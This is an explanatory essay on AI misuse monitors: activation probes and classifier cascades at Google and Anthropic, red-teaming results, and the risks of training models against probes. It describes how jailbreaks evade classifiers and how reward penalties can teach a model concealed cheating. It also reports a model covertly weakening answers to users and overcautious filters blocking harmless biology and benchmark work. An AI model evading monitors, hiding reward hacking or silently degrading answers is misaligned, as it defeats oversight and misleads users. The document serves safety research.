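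Antivirus companies ran into the same limit, because malware authors looked for whatever each better scanner still missed. The Gemini results don't show that every probe must fail this way. A large share of the disguised requests were still flagged, and the study didn't test whether a probe on Gemini's replies would have caught the rest. Such a probe might have, because the reply to a disguised request for attack code still has to contain working code.

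### The probes in use

Kramár and colleagues call Google's use of the probes successful, but they give no error rates from real traffic after the launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a later model, evaluates the safeguards against cyber misuse separately for coverage and for resistance to jailbreaks. Separate evaluations make sense given the earlier results, in which the rolling probe missed 3% of long attacks but 42.5% of disguised ones.

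Google now also gives trusted cyber defenders the model without its cyber guardrails, before other customers get access, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). This reduces false alarms, since at the rolling probe's rate, a security professional who asked 100 harmless security questions would trigger about seven. The exemption also lets Google be stricter with everyone else, but an attacker who took over an exempt account would face fewer obstacles.

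Google can also learn from attacks it finds elsewhere. After it discovered PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that queries a language model for commands, Google disabled the attackers' assets, and Google DeepMind used what it learned to strengthen its protections against misuse. Antivirus companies also learn from new samples, but Google can update a monitor on its own servers for every user at once.

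## Anthropic's classifiers and the Fable 5 update of July 2026

Anthropic also uses a cascade with a probe in front of a language model. It has paid outsiders to attack the complete system, and in 2026 it publicly changed its safeguards several times, once after a government order took a model off the market.

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers because their training examples come from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not help with making certain controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but used 23.7% more computing power. Further testing also revealed new ways around it. In response, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system as Constitutional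 Classifiers++, published in January 2026.

### Judging a reply together with its request

The old system had two classifiers, one that processed only the user's request and one that processed only Claude's reply. This was a weakness because the meaning of a reply often depends on the question. "Yes, two spoonfuls should be enough" could be about salt in a soup or about a poison, and a classifier given only the reply can't distinguish the two.

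Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then reads the reply alongside it in small batches as Claude writes. Previously, an attacker could split the meaning between the request and the reply so that each looked harmless. Now the attacker has to make the whole exchange look harmless to the classifier while still letting Claude work out from the same text what they want. Some disguised requests also become recognisable once Claude starts to answer them.

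The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a fairly large model now had to process every reply. The researchers first reduced the compute by having a smaller text classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. Then they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

### How the probe scores an unfinished reply

The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude and computes a score at each token. One alarm is enough to stop a reply, so every token is another chance for a false alarm, as with Google's MultiMax probe.

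Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the scores. If z is the probe's total for a token before the sigmoid (w·x + b), then during training the probe uses the average of the latest 16 totals:

smoothed total at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token has a total of 10 and each of the 15 tokens before it has a total of −2. Without smoothing, the score at that token would be almost 1. With smoothing, the average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, which gives a score of 0.22 and no alarm. If all 16 tokens in a harmful passage have totals of 3, the average is 3 and the score is 0.95.

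In use, the probe has a running average instead, which it updates at each token:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × zₜ

This needs only one stored number, while the 16-token window needs the last 16 totals. With a = 0.1, the odd token would move the average from −2 to −0.8, and the effect would then fade. Google's rolling probe uses similar windows of ten tokens. Too much smoothing hides a short harmful passage by averaging it with the surrounding text. In the researchers' tests, windows of around 16 tokens worked best.

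They also changed how the probe learns. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply before it is complete. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, because half the examples that start this way have the label "harmful". To avoid this, the researchers gave each position in an exchange a weight:

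weight of position t = e^(smoothed total at t) / sum of e^(smoothed total) over all positions

If an exchange had three positions, with smoothed totals of −3, 0 and 3, their weights would be 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. Training therefore concentrates on the positions the probe scores highest. The harmless beginning of a harmful exchange has little effect, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large one. Smoothing and weighting each made the probe harder to get past, and using both worked best.

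### Why a probe and a text classifier catch different things

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with this text classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they always miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by how suspicious each detector rated them, and the probe's ranking differed more from the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings differed from each other.

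A plausible reason for their different mistakes is that the text classifier is a separate, smaller model that has to interpret the exchange from scratch, while the probe uses what Claude has already computed. Unusual wording that Claude can interpret but the smaller model can't may evade the text classifier and still be detectable in Claude's activations. Conversely, a prompt that manipulates Claude may distort the activations the probe uses without affecting the separate model in the same way. The rankings show that the two make different mistakes, but not why.

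Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output much more easily than its internal representations. The 7,000 exchanges are weak evidence for this because they already existed when the researchers tested the probe, and nobody had adapted them to it. A year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. The system then combines the two totals:

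final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

If the probe's total is 2 and the text classifier's is −3, the final total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strong harmless result from the classifier can outweigh a weak flag from the probe. But, as in Google's cascade, the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass on. Anyone who could easily keep the probe from flagging an exchange while still getting useful answers from Claude would have defeated the whole system.

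### The red-teaming record

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could do this. Participants received eight questions about weapons and looked for a single method to get Claude to answer as many as possible. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. The table compares the four systems, with computation measured relative to the old system.

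| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

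Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours testing the final system. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier (150/3.5 ≈ 43). Relative to the old system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The new design accounts for only a small part of the often-cited drop in refusals from 0.38%, the rate for the first published version, to 0.05%. By the time of these tests, Anthropic's own version of the old system refused only 0.073%. The system with the probe needed far less compute but refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

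The vulnerability counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with nearly 19 expected at the old rate, and that gap is harder to attribute to luck. The newer systems are therefore probably more robust than the old one, but there isn't enough data to rank them against each other. Comparing vulnerabilities per query also doesn't account for the extra help later red-teamers received, including sample questions with the grading criteria, or for the fact that the systems protected different Claude models.

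A universal jailbreak is more dangerous, because one method works across a whole subject. Red-teamers found four that got the old system to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail, after an average of 27 hours' work each by their own estimates. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against either cascade. Experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, so the programme's results may understate what other attackers can do.

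Automation has since made human hours a poor measure of difficulty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with the best entries from human contests against its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equally well in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the contests had run for weeks or months. Outsiders running a similar system would expose every query to Anthropic, while Anthropic can run its own before release and use the results to train the next classifier.

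### What disguise costs the attacker

Malware works as well after crypting as before, apart from some extra size and delay, but jailbreaks often make the model worse at the attacker's task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They applied two jailbreak methods that had evaded the old classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

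Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Claude originally scored 49 points above guessing. The first method reduced that margin to 7 points, and the second reduced it to 24. An attacker who relies on such answers for a long series of laboratory steps would run into many errors and may not be able to tell which steps are wrong.

This is the clearest measured difference between jailbreaks and malware, and it favours the defender, but it comes from two methods tested on one model. The researchers stress how much the two results differ, because this suggests that attackers could find a third method that loses fewer points. Neither method was the kind that only the exchange classifier can recognise, so the loss from getting past the newer systems remains unmeasured. A more capable model might also lose just as many points and still be capable enough to be dangerous.

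### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It gave selected cyber defenders the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company then suspended both models. Researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government put export controls on both models on June 12, which barred foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

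Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small share of cases, though too little to help an attacker.

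The sequence closely resembles an antivirus update. Outsiders report something the detector missed, the company collects examples and trains a new version, and every user gets it at once. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, much as a scanner's detection rate applies to a virus already in its database. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a variant designed to evade it.

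It isn't clear whether the episode is evidence about activation monitors in particular. Anthropic describes its classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems" and doesn't say whether the new one reads activations. The description fits a separate text classifier better than a probe, but the January system had both, and an outsider couldn't tell from a blocked request which one had flagged it.

Anthropic also disputes that the jailbreak was serious. Several weaker models it tested could find the same vulnerabilities, and all of the models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic later drafted a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreak severity, on which a jailbreak rates 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would seem to rate 0, though Anthropic has an interest in a low rating.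 The model was still unavailable for nearly three weeks afterward. Antivirus companies rarely faced this kind of pressure, because a missed virus didn't usually lead a government to cut off the scanner's customers.

### A deliberately wide safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

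As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, clearly harmful requests score at least 80, and an attacker can disguise any request so that its score drops by 20. If the classifier blocks everything above 75, the disguise gets harmful requests through if they originally scored 95 or less. If it blocks everything above 50, clearly harmful requests still score at least 60 after the disguise and are blocked. The disguise then helps only with requests that originally scored between 50 and 70, most of which are harmless. Anthropic describes the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

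Most defenders can't tolerate so many false alarms. Fable 5's false alarms do relatively little damage because the system notifies the user and sends the flagged request to a weaker Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. The table shows how Anthropic intends to handle cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, disguising malware from antivirus products | Block |
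| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

If the classifiers work as intended, Fable 5 won't help malware authors get past a virus scanner, the oldest task in this history.

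The margin was wide enough to disrupt independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 at launch because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

The biology filter was even stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The August 7 update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which the filter sends a request to a weaker model, by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers questions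 about topics such as symptoms and lab results itself, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

Antivirus companies usually started with a narrow signature and widened it as variants appeared, so each variant could infect its first victims before the signature covered it. Anthropic instead started with a wide filter, which flagged ordinary users' harmless requests until the company learned to exclude them. Narrowing the filter risks letting some disguised requests through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

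### Visible and invisible safeguards

Telling users that the system has switched models is fair to them, but it also lets an attacker know that the last attempt failed. Malware authors paid Scan4You for this kind of information. At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that did not reveal it.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a passage in the 319-page system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. According to the passage, when Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the system card, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, these requests came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

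AI researchers objected within hours. Many felt they should be told whenever a tool won't do what they ask. On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic said it would make this safeguard visible too. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The invisible version had an advantage for defense, because a weakened answer leaves an attacker even less sure than a refusal would that a filter intervened. But users flagged by mistake would be just as unsure. A researcher might build on a weakened answer for weeks without knowing to complain. Anthropic would then miss complaints that could help it find false alarms, and the August update to the biology filter shows how much a developer can gain from finding them. Antivirus products nearly always notify the user when they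 block a file, and they would be hard to trust if they quietly damaged it instead.

### Self-assessment

A monitor can also withhold feedback without changing the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction to the conversation, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little computation because the intermediate results from reading the conversation are still in memory and the assessment is only a few tokens long.

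At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any kind of misuse that both miss.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), also says that recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate. The monitor can therefore improve along with the model, whereas a more sophisticated virus doesn't improve a scanner. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the detector still caught nearly as many cases of the missing kind. This may be the method's most useful property, because a probe can struggle with kinds of harm that its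 examples don't cover.

Self-assessment worked poorly for live blocking. It lowered the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording had triggered it and try another. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Every night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends the accounts with many serious flags to a safety team. A false positive rate of 1% is tolerable here. An ordinary account with 100 conversations would get one false flag on average, and if the errors were independent, its chance of getting ten or more would be less than one in ten million. Anthropic found over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer this way.

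The method's output is text that Claude writes, so it isn't an activation monitor in the usual sense. It closely resembles the Did-You-Lie probe, which also asks a model about what it has just written but reads the activations instead of the answer. Both depend on the model being monitored. A jailbreak that gets Claude to help might also lead it to judge the conversation harmless, and a model hiding something of its own could give a false report.

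The background checks are as invisible to users as the weakened answers were. They don't make answers worse, which removes the main objection from June, but some people will object to being monitored at all. The accusation in the Chinese report's headline is that Claude secretly monitors its users around the clock.

### Holding models back until the filters improve

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). As with the July classifier, it is unclear from the explanation whether the problem lay in probes,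 text classifiers or both.

The disclosure suggests that a filter good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, even if nobody finds a new way around it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmful requests gets through. The developer may accept that rate if the model's answers add little to what an attacker can find elsewhere. But if the next model could guide an attacker through an entire operation, the same rate would allow much more harm, and the developer would need a better filter to keep the risk the same.

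An AI developer controls both the monitor and the model that the monitor protects, so it can delay the model's release until the monitor is ready. Antivirus companies couldn't delay the release of a virus, and they usually saw it only after it had reached someone's computer. Delaying a model costs the developer revenue, and it works only as long as attackers can't get a similar model from a developer that didn't wait.

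## Using probes as a training signal

A developer can use a probe to train a model as well as to monitor it. If a probe detects lies, for example, the developer can reduce the reward for responses with high probe scores to make lies rarer. This is most appealing for behaviour that is hard to judge from text alone. However, training may produce obfuscated activations instead of honest answers.

How directly training pushes against the probe depends on how the developer uses the score.

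### Sending gradients through the probe

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. At each step, software computes a gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

A developer can add the probe's score to the loss:

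total loss = ordinary loss + λ × probe score

The number λ sets how much the probe counts. The software traces the score back through the probe's formula to the activations, and from there to the model's weights. For a linear probe with score p and weights w, the effect of each activation on the score is

p × (1 − p) × w

The example probe from earlier had weights (1.5, −1, 2) and gave one exchange a score of 0.95. The formula then gives about (0.07, −0.05, 0.09), so training pushes the first and third activations down and the second up. The direction for each activation the probe reads depends only on the probe's weights and current score, not on whether the model is lying. The score can fall because the model lies less, or because its activations have moved while it lies as much as before, which may take a smaller change.

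### Using the score only as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The standard formula is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(y) × ∇log π(y)]

Here J is the average reward, π(y) is the probability that the model writes response y, and R(y) is the reward for that response. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and E means the average over the responses the model writes. R(y) is just a number that sets how strongly training pushes to make y more likely. Developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that responses with below-average rewards become less likely.

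If the developer subtracts λ times the probe's score p(y) from the task score, the formula becomes

∇J = E[(task(y) − λ × p(y)) × ∇log π(y)]

Reinforcement learning normally uses the probe's score but not its gradient. When the probe reads the model being trained, its score also depends on the model's weights, so the exact gradient of the average reward includes another term, −λ × E[∇p(y)]. Treating the reward as a fixed number omits this term, and with it the information about how to change each activation to lower the probe's score.

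Training can then act on the probe's score only through the responses it reinforces. At any one step, the model's activations depend only on the text it has read and written, so two responses to the same prompt can get different scores only if their wording differs. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can vary its wording in many ways. If one way of reasoning about a cheat happens to get a lower score, training will reinforce it. The formula never directly rewards the model for writing the same text with different activations, although the activations shift as a side effect whenever the weights change.

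Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that he doesn't know how much harder it is to break a probe when training doesn't pass gradients through it. One commenter guessed that reinforcement learning might do more damage than passing gradients through the probe. Those gradients would probably disable only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model a less detectable way of reasoning that gets past many probes.

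### When concealment pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is the task score minus 0.5 times the probe's score, and that the model can respond in three ways.

| Response | Task score | Probe score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| Open cheating | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, cheating would earn a reward of 1 and honest work 0.6. With the penalty, open cheating earns slightly less than honest work, so a model that only tried these two would gradually become honest. But concealed cheating earns far more than either, and once the model starts doing it, training will make it more common.

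Even weak concealment can make cheating more rewarding than honest work. Cheating earns 1 − 0.5p, where p is the probe score, so it beats the 0.575 earned by honest work whenever p is below 0.85. A cheat with a probe score of 0.8 earns 0.6, and each further drop in the score increases the reward. Training could therefore bring the score down to 0.1 through a series of small improvements in concealment.

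A heavier penalty has limited benefit. The developer would have to multiply the probe's score by more than 8, instead of 0.5, for honest work to earn more than concealed cheating. At 10, honest work earns 0.1 and concealed cheating earns 0. But an honest response that scored 0.2 on the probe would earn −1.4, so training would also teach the model to avoid honest responses that look a little like cheating. It may work better to make high task scores achievable honestly. If the model could get a task score of 1 through honest work, it would earn 0.975 under the original penalty, more than it could by concealed cheating.

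Whether concealed cheating appears in training also depends on chance. If the model conceals a cheat in 1 of 10,000 responses, 100,000 training responses will include about ten examples. If the rate is one in a billion, the chance of even one example is about 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the rate stays constant, but all responses depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one response can make similar ones more likely, even if the model has never produced them.

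*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports experiments showing that adversaries who optimise against activation monitors can defeat them, though this somewhat reduces the model's performance on a complex task. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models can also learn to evade a monitor during training.

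Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a way to use a monitor in training without penalizing the cheating it detects, so the model has no penalty to avoid by concealing its cheating. GRAFT confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of weights, which the developer removes after training. Removing these weights can also prevent cheating that the monitor didn't detect. Hu and colleagues have so far tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

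### Which traits spread

The example treats each response as a unit that becomes more or less common, much like an organism in an evolving population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also applies to training. For any trait that one can score in a response, such as flattery or a high probe score, a training step changes the average by

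ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is the response's trait score, and Δs is how much that score changes for the same response. The weight ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. Biologists call this term selection and the other term transmission.

Suppose a model gives two responses equally often, with probe scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the average score is 0.5. A training step changes their probabilities to 40% and 60%, which by itself lowers the average to 0.42. The step also shifts the model's activations so that each response now scores 0.05 less, and the average falls to 0.37. Selection (the change in probabilities) accounts for 0.08 of the drop, and transmission (the change in each response's score) accounts for 0.05.

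When the probe's score is used only as a reward, training directly changes which responses the model produces (selection), and changes the activations for a given response (transmission) only as a side effect. Training with gradients through the probe changes those activations directly. A developer can measure transmission by saving some early responses and running them through later versions of the model. If the probe's scores for the same harmful text have dropped, the activations have changed and the probe needs checking, whatever the cause.

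Soubki and colleagues also show that a trait can spread without being rewarded. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. In a simpler simulation, traits that tended to accompany high rewards became more common, but a trait that no response showed could not spread.

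A monitor could lose accuracy in the same way even if the developer doesn't use it in the reward. For example, if brief reasoning tends to accompany correct answers and also gives the probe less to detect, then rewarding correct answers alone would train the model to be harder to monitor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, and adds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. A trick that works on one task in a hundred is reinforced only on that task, while a general strategy is reinforced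 on all of them. If concealment follows the same pattern, penalising a model with one probe on every task would favour a general way to lower that probe's score.

### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

The most encouraging experiment with probes as rewards is on hallucinations, false claims that a language model states as fact, and comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Checking such claims normally takes an expert or a language model with web search, and both are too slow and expensive to use on every response in training.

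Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims made by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. Their method, called RLFR, then works as follows:

1. One probe locates factual claims in Gemma's text, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim seems false, Gemma reconsiders it separately and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
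3. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the text is.

During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, never from the model being trained.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For each suspect claim, the model wrote 32 possible retractions or corrections, and the system used the probes to pick one.

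| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims | 13 |

Much of this reduction doesn't come from the training. Inserting corrections into the untrained model's text already prevented about 25 points' worth of later errors. The trained model without inserted corrections reduced errors by 31% in total, about the same as the untrained model with them.

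Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The probes also picked better corrections. With 256 candidates for each claim, their choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma made by rating its own corrections.

The researchers checked whether the model had found a shortcut, such as reducing its errors by making fewer claims. It made 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 before. Its scores on ten standard tests changed little; the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge. One weakness is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, though the researchers also checked many results by hand.

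They then tested whether the reward probes still worked on activations from the trained model instead of the frozen copy. The system chose among 32 candidates as before, and the share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same with either model's activations. The test used a single training run and shows only that the probes still ranked candidates well; their scores may have changed. The probes that detect false claims, which were not used in the reward, also still worked on the trained model. Without inserted corrections, they caught 61% of hallucinations, and 88% of their alarms were correct.

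In *Features as Rewards*, a post about the study, Goodfire concludes that "changing behavior turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't really test this, because the model could not have earned any reward by changing its own representations. A probe that reads a frozen copy is in effect a text classifier, since its score depends only on the text. The model could still have learned to write text that fools the frozen copy. Encouragingly, it apparently didn't, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that it might with more training.

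Using a frozen copy also limits what the probe can detect. The frozen copy works for hallucinations because the original Gemma already has information about whether a claim is true. But if a model learns during training that a certain line of code passes a test without solving the problem, the frozen copy may not represent that line as cheating, because it never learned the trick. A probe on the model in training could detect the cheat, but the model's own activations would then affect its reward.

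### Training a model to be less toxic

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested both a penalty that uses gradients and a method that doesn't. The model was a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma without safety training, prompted to reply to toxic online comments. A separate text-only classifier classified 23% of the model's replies as toxic.

In the method without gradients, the model wrote five replies to each comment. The researchers used a linear probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model to be more likely to write replies like the least toxic one. They repeated this with the average score of ten probes, and again with the text classifier instead of a probe. They then measured how well three kinds of probe could still detect toxicity: those used in training, those held out of training, and new ones trained on the final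 model.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes were slightly worse than the text classifier at reducing toxicity, but they remained accurate after training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their probe scores encourages the model to preserve the information the probes use. This is doubtful, because the training formula contains only the probabilities of the two replies, whichever detector chose them. The probes scored replies from the original model before training began, so nothing rewarded the model for changing its activations, which was also true in Goodfire's experiment.

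That doesn't explain why probes did worse after training with the text classifier. The difference may be noise. The researchers ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so 11% and 14% differ by three replies. New probes also did worse than old ones in that version, which is odd because the new ones were trained on the final model's activations.

The gradient-based method trained the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty. Training without the probe raised the share of toxic replies to 38%, compared with 35% when training used one probe or ten. The probes used in training had an AUROC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. New probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973.

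This looks like mild evasion of the particular probes in the loss, which retraining the probes could fix. The loss encouraged evasion by rewarding the model for predicting toxic text while penalising activations that looked toxic to the probes. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to represent toxicity in a form the probes don't detect. In a single short run, the model's representation shifted only slightly towards such a form, and its behaviour barely improved.

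### The "most forbidden technique"

In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". If the model learns to hide what the tool detects, the model is still unsafe and the tool no longer works.

The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, about using interpretability to guide training. Critics accused the company of promoting the forbidden technique. Some also suspected that it planned to sell such methods to the leading AI developers, who might use them to make models more capable and, in the process, ruin the tools needed to check whether those models are safe.

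Nanda replied that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid training on its activations. Activations might also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it detected a test. He thinks researchers should find out how much damage each method does before anyone rules one out.

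Nanda also argues that training tends to take the easiest path. If a model can get a high reward only by breaking the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If honest work also gets a high reward, breaking the probe only has to be harder than becoming honest. In the earlier example, the honest task score is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second. Goodfire calls the same principle "not fighting gradient descent" and offers its hallucination experiment as early evidence that it works.

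One participant in the discussion pointed out that developers have long trained models against something like a probe. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, is often a language model with a linear probe on its last layer, and interpretability tools kept working despite this training. But a reward model is normally a separate network from the model being trained, so this precedent supports Goodfire's use of a frozen copy more than it supports probes that read the model being trained.

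Critics also worry about the burden of proof. One argued that developers will use any method that helps unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. If penalising a model with a probe appears to eliminate cheating, a company may not check whether the cheating is just hidden. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily demonstrate such concealment. He added that they would also need to show that the tool damaged by the training mattered. He said misuse probes are the only important use of model internals that anyone has shown so far.

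### Held-out monitors

The critics mainly want developers to keep some detectors out of training, much as researchers set aside test examples. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that activations are particularly valuable for this because they are the last thing left to check. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check its activations. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no further way to check whether it is really gone. Nanda answered that activations can support many kinds of detector. If training defeats linear probes, more complex probes may still work, and if it hides one concept, others may remain readable.

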